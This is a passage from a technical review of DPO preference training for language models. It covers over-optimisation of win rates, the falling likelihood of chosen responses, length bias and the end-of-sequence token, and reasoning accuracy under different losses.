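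To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier research on reward models:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. This formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they don't single out this formula.

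The size of the hump varied with the model and the loss. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. Rafailov and colleagues also found the pattern in the newer Gemma2-2B on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, but in that experiment they plotted win rates only against the divergence.

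The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. The loss was not strongly related to the win rate, and neither was the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranked the chosen response higher. For IPO, this ranking accuracy was weakly related to the win rate across model sizes, but not among models of the same size, because larger models were better at both ranking and summarising. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which uses models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, reports a similar problem with DPO's loss on held-out pairs. Win rates tended to be better when this loss was higher, so a developer who stopped training at the lowest loss would miss the best checkpoint.

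### Middling likelihoods in Cohere models

In October 2024, Shi and colleagues reported a study of likelihood over-optimisation in larger models and on more varied tasks. They used Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, both of which could already follow instructions. The datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and an in-house collection of more than 100,000 pairs that included code, tool use and conversations in several languages.

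They trained the models for up to one pass through the data with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss related to SLiC, trying six settings of each. Their hinge loss includes an extra term that pushes the likelihood of chosen responses above its level under the reference model. They tracked the chosen likelihood by averaging the log-probability per token over chosen responses in a validation set.

They then gave each model 433 prompts, which included coding tasks, reasoning questions and requests for responses of a certain length. They used a closed reward model, which ranked first on a public leaderboard for such models, to calculate each model's win probability against a competitor, usually GPT-3.5-Turbo. Results against four other competitors, including GPT-4o, were similar.

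The relation between chosen likelihood and win probability was curved. A quadratic had about 24% less fitting error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but one extra constant would normally bring a much smaller improvement. But checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent points.

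Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the chosen and rejected likelihoods together, with a point for every 50 training steps. The best results were often in the middle of the range, rather than where the chosen likelihood was high and the rejected one low, as intuition would suggest. Win probabilities were lower when the gap between the two likelihoods was very wide, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through UltraFeedback.

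This is decent evidence against treating a high chosen likelihood as a goal in itself. But a model that has hardly changed during training also keeps a high chosen likelihood, so some of the poor results at high likelihoods may only mean that the model had learned little.

### Diversity and factual recall

Shi and colleagues attribute the early gains to more diverse output. They measured diversity by counting the different phrases of one to five words in a model's responses, with a correction so that short responses gained no advantage. For each loss function, the runs with a lower chosen likelihood produced more varied text, and early in training their win probabilities also rose. They suggest that when the chosen responses lose some probability, the model has more alternatives to pick from and can handle unfamiliar prompts better.

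Diversity and quality rose together early on, but this doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. The count of different phrases also kept rising after win probabilities had started to drop. By then, according to Shi and colleagues, the responses included irrelevant or nonsensical words. A count like this can rise because a model finds more good answers or because it starts to ramble.

On factual questions, by contrast, models with a higher chosen likelihood tended to score better. Shi and colleagues tested the models on 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestionsOpen and 7,993 from TriviaQA. They used word-level F1, which is high when a response contains the words of the reference answer and few others, so it penalises long correct answers. When asked where Dakar is on the world map, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. A model with a middling likelihood scored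 8.7% for two correct sentences that named Senegal and the Atlantic coast.

To check whether wordiness explained the trend, they asked GPT-4o to mark the 7B model's answers to NaturalQuestionsOpen as correct or incorrect. All the scores were higher, but the trend was similar. So the models with lower chosen likelihoods probably did recall fewer facts, at least on that dataset.

This fits the argument that a fall in likelihood is more dangerous when few responses are right, since variety helps little when a question has one answer. However, these plots show the likelihood of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, not of the answers to the trivia questions. The models may have forgotten facts because they had changed a lot in general, regardless of how the likelihood of the chosen responses changed.

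### Two warning signs

If a lower likelihood helps only up to a point, developers need to know when to stop. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both computed from the model's next-token probabilities without a judge.

One is a downturn in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the ten most likely tokens:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The table shows how it works in an invented example with three tokens instead of ten.

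| Stage of training | Token from the chosen response | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The token from the chosen response loses probability at every stage. At first the lost probability spreads over the alternatives, so entropy rises, and the chosen token is still the most likely one. Later, probability concentrates on a single alternative, which becomes the most likely token, and entropy falls. Entropy therefore distinguishes the two phases, while the chosen likelihood alone does not because it falls steadily through both.

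In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as win probability. In some DPO and IPO runs with the 35B model on the in-house dataset, entropy clearly dropped after 500 steps, and win probability dropped with it. In the 7B runs on that dataset, win probability improved when entropy began to rise again.

The late stage resembles the squeezing effect, in which probability gathers on a few tokens. But entropy doesn't measure whether those tokens are good. In the earlier example with four responses, entropy falls from 1.90 bits under the reference model to 1.23 under the good policy, A, and to 0.99 under the bad policy, B. A downturn is therefore a reason to inspect the model's responses, but doesn't prove damage.

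The other warning sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. It appeared in the hinge-loss runs, where win probability declined and entropy kept rising because probability spread from the top ten to the thousands of less likely tokens rather than concentrating on one. As probability spreads this way, responses become more random, and a model may start mixing languages.

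Shi and colleagues' sampling method probably reduced this effect. At each step, they sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability, so a token outside the top ten could appear only where the top ten held less than 75%. With unrestricted sampling, the same model would have produced such tokens more often.

Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring both quantities and stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold. They found only that the turning points tend to coincide within a run, so the right threshold for a new model or dataset is still unknown.

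### Later studies

In more recent experiments, quality also declined with continued training, although most of them tracked the distance from the reference model and not the chosen likelihood. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a rise in quality followed by a fall as common among methods of this kind.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR after SFT. With β at 0.01, win rates for DPO and most of the variants they tried, including one with an NLL term, peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence grew. The result is similar to the one for the Pythia models, though this study used a newer model and a different judge.

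With their own method, win rates kept rising or stayed flat, even though the training responses became less likely in these runs too. The method gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the pair's two responses become less likely under the trained model relative to the reference model. These weights fell during training, so the model learned less and less from the pairs and in effect stopped at a square-root divergence of about 5.5.

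Pipano and colleagues recorded the chosen likelihood and the win rate after successive passes through TL;DR. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and two alternatives. One was χPO, which adds a second kind of penalty for moving away from the reference model. The other was their own method, SquaredPO, which in effect raises β for a response as that response becomes less likely. A GPT-4 model compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's. The table gives the win rates in per cent, with margins of error between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

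| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

With DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen summaries fell with every pass, and far more steeply than with SquaredPO. By the fourth pass, the DPO model lost to the model it started from in almost two out of three comparisons. Before that, its win rate had reached only 51.8%, barely better than a tie. An instruction-tuned model that can already write summaries may have little to gain from these preference pairs.

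The usual harmless explanation for the fall, that earlier training on the chosen responses had left their likelihood little room to rise, also doesn't fit this run. Pipano and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model without first training it to imitate the chosen summaries, so the average chosen likelihood probably had room to rise. Both the likelihood and quality fell, which counts in favour of the view that a falling chosen likelihood harms the model.

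The results after one pass count against a simple version of that view, because a somewhat larger fall in likelihood did no measurable harm. Chosen summaries had lost more probability under DPO than under SquaredPO, but the two models were about equally good. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.6% and 29.2%, and their scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, were 7.925 and 7.924 out of 10.

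Pipano and colleagues measured these win rates with only one base model, which they trained with LoRA. LoRA adjusts only a small set of added weights, but they expect full training to give similar results. Model size is a larger gap in the evidence. The 6.9B Pythia model was less prone to over-optimisation than the 1B model, but Shi and colleagues still found a curve at 35B, so results for much larger models are hard to predict.

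### Likelihood or distance

The main weakness of these studies is that they can't separate the effect of the chosen likelihood from the effect of distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues got similar curves from the two plots, but after SFT the fall in likelihood is nearly a measure of distance, so the curves would have looked alike whichever of the two affected win rates.

Separating the effect of chosen likelihood from that of distance would require models that are equally far from the reference model but differ in chosen likelihood. Shi and colleagues had a better chance of finding such models, because theirs started from general instruction tuning and the link between likelihood and distance was probably looser. But they plotted win probability against likelihoods, not distance. SquaredPO doesn't separate the two effects either, because it keeps both chosen and rejected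 responses near their original probabilities.

There is reason to think that distance could produce the hump by itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied models that pursue the scores of a separate reward model, as in RLHF. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons is only roughly right. A small move towards the responses it prefers therefore brings real improvement, while a large move mostly exploits its errors. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as

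$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the model may spend. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further brings no more benefit and risks a decline. More data helps slowly, since ten times as many comparisons raise $\log M$ by only 2.3.

They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70B reward model as the source of true preferences and training smaller reward models on its choices. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results. One of their procedures was best-of-N, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The limit on useful movement still applies there, even though best-of-N doesn't train the language model and so no gradient step can lower a chosen response's probability.

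Aouad and colleagues didn't test DPO, but DPO also learns its implicit reward from a limited number of comparisons, so it probably has a similar limit. In that case, win rates would rise and then stall or decline as the model moved away from the reference model, and the falling likelihood would only measure how far it had moved. This is close to the by-product view. The fall could still do separate harm, but the hump in win rates is poor evidence of it.

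According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, a variant called TR-DPO updates the reference model during training because its developers attribute the decline to a loss surface that flattens as the margin grows. This explanation doesn't require the falling likelihood to cause harm either.

### Judges as proxies

GPT-4 and reward models stand in for human readers, so a lower win rate may mean that responses got worse or only that they moved away from what the judge scores highly. Nguyen and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The decline in their runs therefore can't come from a mismatch between the labels and the judge, although people might still disagree with both.

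The opposite error is also possible, because win rates can rise while a model deteriorates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports experiments with online DPO, which samples new pairs from the model during training and has a judge label them. With a weak judge, win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks dropped by more than 10%. With a stronger judge, win rates stayed around 50–60%. Because those models trained on the judge's verdicts, they could learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the Pythia study, GPT-4 judged only the finished summaries, so such exploitation is less of a concern.

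The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO with β = 0.01 had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 1.5% lower on average than the paper's proposed method on a collection of accuracy benchmarks. The difference is small, but it fits the results on factual questions, where the models with the best win probabilities did not recall the most.

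Tasks with checkable outcomes can be scored without a judge. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that require a model to use software tools. One combination improved the results for airline, retail and banking tasks. Another caused overfitting, and the banking score fell to 0.01. After training with a third, the model could no longer do airline and retail tasks that it had handled before.

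The paper links these failures to negative implicit rewards for chosen responses, meaning the trained model was less likely than the reference model to take actions known to be correct. A wide margin had hidden this problem. The explanation is plausible because a customer's request often has only one correct sequence of actions, so any probability that sequence loses goes to incorrect ones. But it holds only if the successful combination lowered the likelihood of correct actions less than the failed combinations did.

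## Response length and the falling likelihood

Judges tend to favour longer responses, so if models grow wordier as the chosen likelihood falls, some of the early gains in win rate may be due to length. DPO does often make models wordier, but the size of the fall in chosen likelihood does not reliably predict how much wordier they become.

### Sums and averages

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it falls more for a long response than for a short one even when every token's log-probability falls by the same amount. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, but a large change in a single token can have little effect on the average.

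| Response | What changes | Summed fall | Fall per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | Every token loses 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 400 tokens | Every token loses 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 400 tokens | One token loses 10 | 10 | 0.025 |

In the last row, one token has become about 22,000 times less probable, yet the average fall is half that of the other two rows. Such outliers occur in real training. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that the token that lost the most log-probability in each response had typically lost about 10, while most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction.

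DPO's margin also uses the sum, so length affects training as well as measurement. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the sum overestimates the reward of a chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one, which leads to verbosity. *Limite 1B*, a 2026 technical report, describes a version of DPO that instead uses the mean log-ratio per token, so that a difference in length is not mistaken for a difference in quality.

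That argument assumes that the tokens have become more probable. When likelihoods fall, the bias changes sign. Suppose β is 0.1, every token in both responses has lost 0.05 in log-probability, and the responses have 400 and 300 tokens. The margin $m$ is −0.5 if the longer response is the chosen one and +0.5 if the shorter one is. The weight on the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, is 0.62 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. DPO therefore gives about 1.6 times as much weight to the pair with the longer chosen response, even if the two pairs have the same difference in quality.

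A general fall in likelihood could therefore teach a model to be wordy even if the data had no length bias overall. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that in 1,000 randomly sampled pairs, DPO's loss was large when the chosen response was longer and small when it was shorter. The match with this explanation is suggestive, but the larger loss could have other causes.

### The direct test

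Shi and colleagues tested whether their Command R models grew wordier as the likelihood fell. If so, the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses should correlate negatively with the average length of the model's outputs. Across checkpoints from the DPO, IPO and hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback, the correlation was −0.114 for the 7B model (p = 0.266) and 0.198 for the 35B model (p = 0.173). Neither is statistically significant.

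This is good evidence against a strong linear relationship, but a modest one could have gone undetected. The reported figures imply about 97 checkpoints at 7B and 49 at 35B. Treating the checkpoints as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.31 to 0.09 at 7B and −0.09 to 0.45 at 35B. The true uncertainty is larger because the checkpoints are not independent.

Pooling the runs could also hide a relationship if outputs get longer as the likelihood falls within each DPO run, but differences between runs and losses cancel out the pattern. A linear test would miss a curve like the one Shi and colleagues found for win probability.

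### Long outputs from slightly longer data

The evidence that DPO makes responses longer is much stronger. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens versus 35.2 in TL;DR and 79.6 versus 75.7 in HH. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β led to longer answers.

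Most of the growth in length came early. In an HH run with β at 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

They also found that length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward among responses in the dataset, but 30–46% among the model's own answers. They conclude that the wordiness comes from extrapolation, in which the implicit reward rises with length for answers unlike those it was trained on.

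Part of this correlation probably arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On average, a model gives its own answers a higher probability than the reference model does, so a typical token adds a little to the reward and a longer answer accumulates more. If every token added exactly 0.05, length would explain all of the variation in the implicit reward, even if the model had no preference for long answers.

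In *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones. At every size, it explained the most under tight KL budgets, which keep the model close to the reference model. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

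This result seems to count against the idea that the falling likelihood makes answers longer, because length mattered most where the models had moved least and the chosen likelihood had presumably fallen least. However, the regression measures the share of variation in reward that length explains, not how long the answers are. A model with more room to move can write longer answers and also change in many other ways, so length explains a smaller share.

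Length can also change while the chosen likelihood stays the same. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries from trained DPO models with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five partial responses instead of one improved win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, summaries became extremely long and win rates fell, even though GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor longer responses. Only the search had changed, so the chosen likelihood cannot explain the difference.

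### The end-of-sequence token

A model stops writing when it generates an end-of-sequence token, so making this token less probable lengthens its responses. A model with a 50% chance of stopping after each paragraph will write two paragraphs on average, but if the chance drops to 10%, it will write ten. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) uses this principle to control the length of image captions by adding a constant to the token's score at every step.

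Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and compared each token's log-probability with its value under the reference model. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token's log-probability fell the most on average. With a smaller β, it fell further and outputs generally became longer.

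The table shows their best result for each training method. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model | Average output (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 205 | 7.57 |
| DPO | 359 | 16.25 |
| DPO's loss without the reference model | 745 | 12.84 |

The DPO model wrote 75% more than the original but still scored much better after correction for length, so length alone doesn't explain its gains. Training without the reference model gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities, and outputs were twice as long again.

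A complete chosen response ends with the end-of-sequence token, so when that token becomes less probable, the response's likelihood falls and outputs can get longer. Even a small part of the fall can have a large effect on length. In the paragraph example, outputs become five times as long, while the chosen response's log-likelihood falls by only log 5, or about 1.6. In a 200-token response, that is 0.008 per token, which would be hard to detect in the average that Shi and colleagues used. Their result is therefore compatible with a link between likelihood and length through the end-of-sequence token. A much larger fall spread over other tokens could leave length unchanged.

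Work from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports this account. The outliers that Im and colleagues found fit the idea that a few tokens account for much of the fall, but their plots show how much likelihood those tokens lost without identifying them. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes leaving end-of-sequence tokens out of the DPO loss, a practice it takes from Llama 3. The reason given is that the loss would otherwise push the same token's likelihood both up and down. This suggests that developers have had trouble with the token, but the stated benefit is more stable training, not shorter responses.

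Two experiments removed many tokens at once from DPO's sum. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) left out about 50 of the most frequent tokens. Their lists of frequent tokens include end-of-sequence tokens, common words and punctuation. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 50.4% to 53.1%, while leaving out 50 random tokens made no real difference. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, giving no weight to tokens that the chosen and rejected responses shared made outputs longer and more repetitive. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the end-of-sequence token, but the second suggests that removing it from the loss may not make a model's responses shorter.

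*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) examines a similar problem of excessive length in on-policy distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on the student's own outputs. If the two models use different end-of-sequence tokens, training can suppress the student's token even when the teacher would also have stopped.

A response can be too long even if the model stops once it has given a sufficient answer. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses written to avoid saying too little, and the model stayed wordy even when users asked for brevity. Training on the correct end-of-sequence token helped, but training on the whole closing passage helped more. Han found that some responses included too much before they reached a sufficient answer, while others reached one and carried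 on. The study is small and mostly concerns SFT, but DPO could produce both problems too.

### Length bias or the fall

To separate the two causes, we need models whose response length changes for a reason other than the fall in likelihood. Park and colleagues trained such models by adding $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.2, so training on it changes the model less, while training on a pair whose chosen response is shorter changes the model more.

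This correction brought output lengths close to the SFT model's. With a small β, the corrected models wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β at 0.5, but moved significantly further from the reference model. Their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. After SFT, a model that has moved further has usually also lost more chosen likelihood, so these models probably had a larger fall in chosen likelihood without writing longer answers. However, Park and colleagues measured KL divergence rather than the chosen likelihood.

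Length alone does not explain over-optimisation either. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to the 2.8B model on TL;DR, win rates still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the correction may have made the decline worse. In Park and colleagues' HH run, however, the corrected model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and less than 40% of its KL divergence. That run used a different dataset and a single value of β, and its KL divergence may have been too small for a decline to appear.

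The falling likelihood and length bias in the data probably both make the models wordier, but the length bias, which DPO amplifies, probably matters more. A correction aimed only at length removed most of the extra length even though the models still moved far from the reference model, which would be surprising if the fall were the main cause. The fall probably contributes through the end-of-sequence token, and perhaps through the extra weight on pairs with longer chosen responses. Training on pairs matched for length, while tracking the end-of-sequence token separately, would show how much wordiness the fall can produce without length bias in the data.

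## Reasoning accuracy under different training losses

Any harm from a falling chosen likelihood should be clearest in reasoning, but the evidence there is mixed. In one influential comparison, DPO made a model worse at reasoning while two other losses improved it. In several later experiments, however, plain DPO raised accuracy.

### Why reasoning may differ from chat

DPO performed poorly in the experiments that Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) reported in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. To explain this, they proposed that a falling chosen likelihood matters more in reasoning than in chat because few answers to a reasoning problem are correct.

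A problem with a single answer still has many correct solutions, because the same steps can appear in different words or in a different order. Suppose that when one correct solution becomes less likely, the lost probability spreads over the model's other outputs in proportion to how likely they already are. Other correct solutions would then receive about 80% of the lost probability on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, but only about 10% on a problem it solves 10% of the time. A falling chosen-response likelihood should therefore do the most harm on problems the model rarely solves.

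Reasoning data may also make the fall in chosen likelihood larger. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem often share many steps, so suppressing the incorrect one has a stronger side effect on the correct one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with gradients on the HH dialogues and on IMDb film reviews. On MATH, the gradients of the two responses in a pair pointed in much more similar directions, and those of the incorrect solutions were consistently larger than those of the correct ones. These are the conditions under which a DPO step lowers the chosen likelihood. This is good evidence that a fall is more likely on mathematics, but it doesn't show that the fall reduces accuracy.

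*ChainPrune* (2026) also attributes a decline in reasoning to the falling chosen-response likelihood, in this case when DPO trains a model to prefer shorter solutions. In one of its examples, the chosen and rejected solutions use identical mathematical steps. Training on such a pair directly suppresses the sound reasoning in the rejected solution, so accuracy might fall even if the chosen likelihood held steady.

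### DPO, KTO and NCA on the same data

Yuan and colleagues trained a family of reasoning models called Eurus. They ran SFT on Mistral-7B with 287,000 correct solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems, along with general instruction data. They then trained the resulting model with three losses on the same preference data, which combined 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

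One of the losses was DPO. Another was KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which labels each response as good or bad on its own instead of comparing two. The third was NCA (noise contrastive alignment), which Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, designed to stop the chosen likelihood from falling. NCA trains the model to guess whether a single response came from the ideal policy or from the reference model. For a preference pair, its loss is

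$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_w))-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(y_w))-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(y_l))$$

The first two terms of NCA's loss depend only on the chosen response, and their sum is lowest when that response's implicit reward is log 2, about 0.69. NCA therefore gives the chosen response a target likelihood above its starting value, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards.

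The table shows some of the results for the 7B model, in per cent. The average covers all twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| LeetCode (coding) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| TheoremQA (university-level) | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 84.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
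| Multi-turn coding | 15.4 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| Multi-turn mathematics | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

Under all three losses, the rejected responses' implicit rewards fell and the margin grew. The chosen responses' rewards dropped below zero under DPO but kept rising under KTO and NCA. At the final step, KTO had the highest chosen reward, followed by NCA and then DPO, which is also the order of the benchmark averages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that raising the chosen reward is especially useful for reasoning. They also tried DPO on a 70B model, but the rewards went to minus infinity and the run failed.

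This comparison is more informative than the checkpoint studies of win rates because all three runs used the same starting model and dataset. The chosen likelihoods rose under KTO and NCA, so SFT had not made the fall under DPO unavoidable.

The correlation between chosen reward and average accuracy rests on only three algorithms, and two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. The agreement also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. On the five single-turn mathematics benchmarks, NCA averaged 56.0 and KTO 55.6, although KTO had the higher chosen reward. NCA also beat KTO overall at 70B, by 59.0 to 58.4. DPO had both the lowest chosen reward and the lowest average, which is a firmer result than the order of the other two. A rising chosen reward did not guarantee improvement on every benchmark, since NCA's rose while its LeetCode score fell by 5.6 points.

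The scores partly support the idea that harm is greatest where correct solutions are rare. DPO cut the LeetCode score by more than half and barely changed the score on ASDiv, which the model had nearly mastered. But on TheoremQA, where the SFT model scored 20%, as it had on LeetCode, DPO did slightly better than SFT. The multi-turn scores also rose, although these tasks were hard for the SFT model. Yuan and colleagues attribute part of that rise to the data, because only the preference pairs contained multi-turn examples.

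KTO and NCA may also have an advantage unrelated to likelihood. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate reward model and added a term to its Bradley–Terry loss that raises the scores of correct solutions and lowers those of incorrect ones. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, accuracy was 87.0% with the term and 77.5% without it. A reward model only scores text, so it has no chosen-response likelihood that could fall. Training on absolute correctness apparently helps with reasoning for some other reason, which could explain part of the gap between DPO and these methods.

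Chen and colleagues likewise found that NCA beat DPO on mathematics and coding. Two of them, Lifan Yuan and Ganqu Cui, also led the Eurus work, so the two papers are not fully independent.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared many more losses under identical conditions. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

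Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. The two best variants were ORPO, at 53.9%, and DPOP, at 53.6%. ORPO combines a preference term with ordinary SFT on the chosen response and uses no reference model, while DPOP adds a penalty whenever the chosen likelihood drops below its starting level. To account for chance differences among the 19 variants tested, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19, to about 0.0026. ORPO's p-value was 0.013 and DPOP's was 0.019, so neither gain was significant. Only SimPO, a length-normalised loss without a reference model, differed significantly from DPO, and it scored lower, at 38.2%. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

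The study is too small to support such a strong conclusion. With five runs per method and a significance threshold of 0.0026, a real difference would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations to be detected 80% of the time, not 0.8 as Li states. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between seeds, so the difference would have to be around 7 points. A real gain of 4 points would be detected only about a quarter of the time. Without the correction for multiple tests, the 95% confidence intervals for ORPO and DPOP both run from about 1 to 7 points above DPO.

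The damage view would also have predicted gains for ORPO and DPOP, since both directly support the chosen likelihood. Both would have passed the significance threshold of 0.025 in a study that had planned to test only those two, but Li planned no such test, so their lead is only suggestive. Li also reports no chosen likelihoods for these runs, and ordinary SFT scored 54.4% in a companion experiment, so ORPO's gain may come from imitation.

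Because of a software bug, 12 of the 20 variants finished training with identical losses under all five seeds. Yet the reported accuracies vary between seeds for every variant, which is hard to reconcile with the identical losses.

Li's results for the 7B model contradict the Eurus ranking. The untrained model scored 75.8%, SFT 76.4%, KTO 80.2% and DPO 83.9%. SimPO scored highest at 85.8%, although it was the worst loss at 1.5B. DPO and SimPO, which depend only on a margin, therefore did better than KTO, which scores each response separately. The rankings may differ because Li's pairs came from the model itself, while the Eurus pairs contained solutions by other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

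Some of these differences reflect format more than reasoning, because the main scores count only answers in the expected form. At 3B, the untrained model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% when the scoring program accepted other formats. In one run, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% and lowered the lenient one to 42.9%. SFT had almost the same effect, with scores of 18.0% and 44.3%. Because SFT raises the likelihood of the solutions it trains on, a falling chosen likelihood is unlikely to explain the drop in the lenient score at 3B. At 7B, DPO still led KTO under lenient scoring, by 85.0% to 82.5%.

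### A wide margin with weak logic

If DPO's objective conflicts with reasoning, models with wider margins might score worse on logic. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested for this pattern in three 7B models, each trained with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. The logic score used two syllogisms and an ordering problem, and measured how much more probability the model assigned to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. Across the 13 runs, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score was −0.91 for LLaMA-2-7B but +0.27 for Mistral-7B.

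The first figure is a good reason not to choose a model by its margin, but it is weak evidence about likelihood displacement because Pollanen measured the margin, not the chosen likelihood. Pollanen also describes LLaMA-2's logic score as flat across the range of β, so even a correlation of −0.91 may reflect small changes in the score.

Three probes are a weak measure of logic. With β at 0.01, Mistral's overall logic score of 0.04 was the average of 2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so the model preferred the wrong answer on two of the three probes. Its accuracy on GSM8K peaked with β at 0.02. Pollanen says the logic score was strongly negative at that setting and takes this as a sign that benchmarks can hide damage to reasoning, but the paper's results list the score as −0.02. GSM8K is also a better test of reasoning, because the model has to solve over a thousand problems rather than rank answers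 to three.

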